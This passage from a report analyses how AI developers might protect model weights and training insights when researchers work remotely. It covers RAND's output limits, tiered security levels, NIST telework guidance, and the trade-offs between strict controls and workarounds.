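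RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of an output limit. That is about 890 bits a second, but RAND says about 100 bits, probably meaning bytes. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte and capping the number of such accounts, for example at 50. One researcher using her whole allowance to steal a one-terabyte model would need 83 years. All 50 working together would need 20 months, or ten if they took a compressed copy half the size, which RAND warns may still perform well.

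These controls would disrupt some research. RAND acknowledges that many current workflows need full access to the weights, including those that use popular software to debug models or study their internals.

### Transfer times for models, code and notes

A connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have, carries 12.5 megabytes a second. Dividing a file's size by that speed gives the least time someone would need to copy it home. The last column uses RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour instead.

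| Material | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 285 years |
| Model with 7 billion parameters, two bytes each | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 4 years |
| Adapter, a small file that modifies a model | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 10 days |
| Folder of training code | 5 MB | 0.4 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| Note describing a training method | 50 KB | 0.004 seconds | 7.5 minutes |

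(The sizes of the code and the note are invented, but they are realistic.)

Even without a limit, copying the largest model home would take 22 hours, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing. But a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would take only 11 hours. RAND warns that for some designs a quarter of the weights might already be dangerous if stolen, and a thief could copy a quarter of the compressed model in under three hours.

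RAND's limit, like Anthropic's, does little to protect the note, because it allows about 130 pages of plain text an hour. The developer could lower the limit further, but a researcher needs to see at least a few pages of results an hour to do her job. A lower limit also wouldn't stop her from reading the note aloud over the phone.

The adapter falls between these cases. It is useless without the model it modifies, so a thief who has only the adapter for a secret model gains little. But if the adapter modifies a model that anyone can download, the thief has everything he needs after eight seconds.

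Stolen weights and stolen methods are also useful to different people. Anyone who has the weights can run the model straight away. Using a training method takes computers, data and skilled engineers, but the method can also be applied to later models, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with plenty of computers might therefore prefer the 50-kilobyte note describing a method to the terabyte of weights.

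### The ladder for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five attackers and add rules for insights on top of the rules for weights. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also follows the rules for levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Main rules for someone working remotely |
|---|---|
| 1 | Security monitoring on laptops and a second login check |
| 2 | Device management software (MDM) on every phone, laptop and tablet that opens insights; encrypted disks; no sharing by text message or private email |
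| 3 | No personal devices for AI research, even over a VPN; no removable media, with rare exceptions; limits on printing, screenshots and the clipboard |
| 4 | Remote work only from approved fixed locations; no storing or sharing of insights on personal devices |
| 5 | No remote work on insights |

Level 2 doesn't rule out personal devices. A researcher who enrols her own phone in the company's device-management software appears to meet the rule. Level 2 also allows local copies of the code on encrypted laptops, whereas the 2024 rules for weights at the same level forbid local copies.

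Level 3 bans personal devices, including private computers that only display a virtual desktop, which the US census data centres allow for some confidential records. The framework doesn't explain why it is stricter than those centres. One good reason would be that malware on a private computer can record the screen, and a picture of the screen may be all a thief needs to steal insights.

At level 3, the developer also labels its sensitive files, and the software uses the labels to stop staff from syncing those files to private cloud accounts. Phones get stricter email settings or no work email.

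It isn't clear whether a researcher's home could qualify at level 4. The rule's short name refers to "approved fixed locations", but its full description specifies a small set of "static office locations" with physical, connectivity and monitoring controls. A home is a fixed location, but few people would accept an employer's monitoring equipment there. The rule clearly excludes hotels and shared workspaces.

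Another level 4 rule bans AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company. This would be a heavy burden on a small developer whose staff depend on another firm's assistant. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could let its staff use its own.

Level 5 restrictions also apply outside working hours. Staff may discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, need permission for some travel, and might have to live on or next to the site. According to the paper, a developer would probably need several years, and perhaps government help, to set up the buildings and staff vetting.

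A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers want the weights more. Its researchers could work on code at home but would face much stricter controls whenever they used the model.

### How experts arrived at these levels

Both reports depend on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people for the weights report, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. For the insights report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, received written contributions from ten more, and interviewed eight experts individually.

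The experts rated whether each kind of attacker could carry out each kind of attack, and whether particular defences would work. The researchers combined the ratings into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the attack scores with the defence scores. They adjusted a level's rules where it looked too weak or too strong. They then asked participants and others in the industry for comments.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Experts from intelligence work mostly thought it essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was necessary or worth the money.

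They also disagreed about measures that slow research down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that people who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be burdensome, and people who stressed the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. They differed over whether the protection justified the burden for a particular company. More security expertise would not settle that question, because the answer depends on how much slower the research becomes and how much the secret is worth. The panel was also poorly placed to estimate the slowdown, since its list of expertise includes four security engineers and four security leaders but only one AI researcher.

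This process can show which rules well-informed people consider reasonable, but not whether banning personal laptops prevents leaks, because nobody compared developers that ban them with developers that don't. The paper is explicit about these limits. It describes the framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and not a standard or a compliance checklist. The framework sets out the protection a developer would probably need to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker, and leaves the developer to decide which insights deserve that protection.

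Level 3 is therefore an estimate of what a company would have to do if it wanted to stop criminal groups and disloyal staff, not a rule that every remote AI researcher should give up her own laptop. A company that publishes most of its methods may have little reason to take these measures.

### The US government's telework guidance

General guidance for employers is more permissive. *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises employers to identify the threats they face and secure both company and personal devices against them. An employer can follow this advice and still let staff work on their own laptops.

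According to MSSP Alert, a trade publication, NIST's recommendations include a written telework policy, a second login check and encryption. Security Magazine lists encrypting sensitive data stored on the devices staff use for telework. This advice is meant to protect work data on the assumption that some of it will be on those devices, whereas RAND's level 2 rule for weights prevents them from being copied there. The two approaches are closer for code and notes, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rely on encrypted laptops at level 2.

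The current version of NIST's guide is the second revision, from July 2016, which predates today's leading AI models and the AI chat accounts that staff can now paste work into. During the first year of the pandemic, NIST (2020) asked for comments on updating the guide, and it closed the consultation that October. No third revision appears to have followed. NIST's *Telework* still lists the 2016 guide as a resource for employers, and notes that work to improve the resources is under way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban personal devices at level 3 and cite the same version as a source on managed alternatives.

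NIST is clearer than RAND about contractors. Its companion guide, *User's Guide to Telework and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD) Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), distinguishes devices controlled by the organisation, by the teleworker or by a third party such as a contractor. RAND's level 3 rule for insights allows "corporate-managed" devices and bans personally owned ones. A contractor's laptop that another company manages could be either allowed or banned under this rule. A developer would need to decide which, because many people outside the company may work on its models.

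### The same day under four arrangements

A researcher working from home might edit code in the morning to make training cheaper, test the change on a 7-billion-parameter model before lunch, and write a two-page note about the result in the afternoon. At nine in the evening, she might find that a longer experiment has crashed. How much of this work could end up in her personal storage depends on how she connects.

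Suppose the researcher uses her own laptop and a VPN. She downloads the code because editing it on her own disk is quicker, and then downloads the model, which takes 19 minutes. By evening the laptop holds the code, the model and the note, and her personal backup program may have copied all of them to another drive. If someone steals her password, a second login check may stop the thief. But malware on the laptop could use her open VPN connection to reach any system she can reach from home, as an intruder did through a LastPass engineer's home computer.

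This arrangement causes few delays, so she has little reason to work around it. She restarts the crashed experiment in two minutes. All the copies on her laptop came from doing her job in the approved way.

When a researcher uses a managed laptop and a remote cluster (a group of linked servers), the model stays on the servers. She edits the code on the laptop, sends it to the cluster and gets back a chart. The laptop holds the code, the chart and her note, but the company controls the disk and can wipe it. To move these files to personal storage, she would have to email them, upload them or use a USB drive, and the company could block or record those transfers.

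A stolen password is also much less useful if the servers accept only company devices, which Anthropic says is true of its systems that hold model weights. Malware on a researcher's company laptop could still act in her name, and how much it could take depends on what she has permission to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know something about another team's secret training recipe. At level 1, her login opens every team's files. At level 2, it opens her own team's files and a summary that the other team has sent her. At level 3, the summary leaves out the techniques themselves, and the company logs the transfer. Someone who stole her login would get the recipe only at level 1, even if she used the same laptop at all three levels.

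The queue is the delay on the cluster most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a researcher has to wait three hours for a free machine to run a ten-minute test. She may own a gaming computer powerful enough to run a small model. She could copy her code to it, download a public model of the same size and run the test without waiting. This would put the new training method on her personal computer, though no secret weights would leave the company.

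A virtual desktop with strict settings keeps the code and the note on the company's servers as well, but she can still photograph the screen. Two or three photographs are enough for the note. A program of 10,000 lines would take about 170 photographs at 60 lines a screen, and the weights of the largest model would take more than 300 million at 3,000 characters a screen.

A thief who can sign in to a researcher's virtual desktop can see everything she sees there and take screenshots. He can also upload files if the desktop's browser can reach the open internet. If only company devices were allowed to connect, he couldn't use his own computer.

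The virtual desktop also makes small tasks awkward. The screen may lag behind a researcher's typing, and she can't copy an error message into a search engine or an AI assistant on her own machine. The quickest solution is to photograph the error with her phone and upload the picture to her private AI account. An error message can include file names and several lines of code, but she may not think of it as confidential.

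If the company allows access to weights only in the office, a researcher can edit code and write notes at home but has to test the model in the building. Nobody can copy the weights to her home through her work connection. An attacker who steals her login from her home computer can get whatever she can open remotely, such as code, documents and messages, but would need another way into the office network to reach the weights.

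The training method has no such protection, because it is in the code and the note, and she can open both at home. RAND's level 5 for insights is therefore stricter than office-only access to weights, because it would require her to do the editing and writing in the office too.

The delays are longer than in any other arrangement. She has to travel in to run a ten-minute test, and the experiment that crashed at nine stays down until morning. She might ask a colleague who is still in the building to restart it under his login, much as hospital staff have used each other's logins to save time. The company's records would then show the wrong person using the weights. Or she might bring a week's results home to avoid going back for them.

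Moving from the personal laptop to the managed laptop and cluster brings the biggest improvement for the least inconvenience. It removes the weights from her home, puts the remaining copies on a disk that the company controls and makes her password much less useful to a thief. The virtual desktop mainly adds protection for code, and office-only access mainly for weights, which were already the hardest part of her work to carry away. She could still take home the idea in her two-page note under all four arrangements.

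### Do strict limits cause more copying?

The main objection to strict limits is that they slow research and push staff toward private tools. If the approved desktop is awkward, a researcher might paste an error message into her private AI account, where the company can't see it. Under looser rules, that data might have stayed on a managed laptop. If many people do this, a company could formally move up a security level yet have more copies of its data in personal storage than before.

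The frameworks acknowledge the first half of this objection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints to begin at level 3, and expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity when protecting insights than when protecting weights. A company can lock up a single file without changing much of the working day, but restricting ideas means restricting conversations, documents and messages. Their analysis of their workshop gives eliminating remote work as an example of a high-cost measure.

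The frameworks also list less secure extra copies, including code and notebooks that researchers keep on personal devices, among the ways attackers get in. They include no estimate of how many such copies a stricter rule would prevent or cause. The evidence that staff work around slow systems comes from other workplaces, such as hospitals, but AI researchers are at least as able as doctors to do so.

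The usual reply is that good remote tools remove the need for copies, and in the researcher's day this is often true. The company could reserve some machines on the cluster for short jobs, so that she doesn't wait three hours to run a ten-minute test. It could put an approved AI assistant inside the virtual desktop, so she can paste the error message there instead of sending it to a private account. It could also let her restart a crashed experiment from home through a function that doesn't expose the weights. Each change would make the approved way quicker than the workaround.

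The reply is most convincing for large models. Hardly anyone wants a terabyte of weights on a laptop that can't run them, so a fast cluster is better for the researcher and safer for the company. The reply is less convincing for notes and messages, because no remote system is likely to be quicker than the researcher's own phone. In the US Defense Department's telework survey, most staff who used outside video services already had all the applications they needed, which is another reason to doubt the reply.

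Better tools also don't stop someone who wants to steal. A disloyal researcher with a fast cluster and an excellent AI assistant can still photograph her screen, and level 3 exists partly to stop people like her. Convenient tools alone will mostly reduce copying by honest staff, but if a company relies only on bans, it may make theft harder while honest staff move more of their work to private accounts.

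A developer could find out which effect is larger by introducing the level 3 limits in some teams a few months before others, the same kind of staggered trial that would test work containers. The developer would need to compare both how much the groups copy and how long their experiments take.
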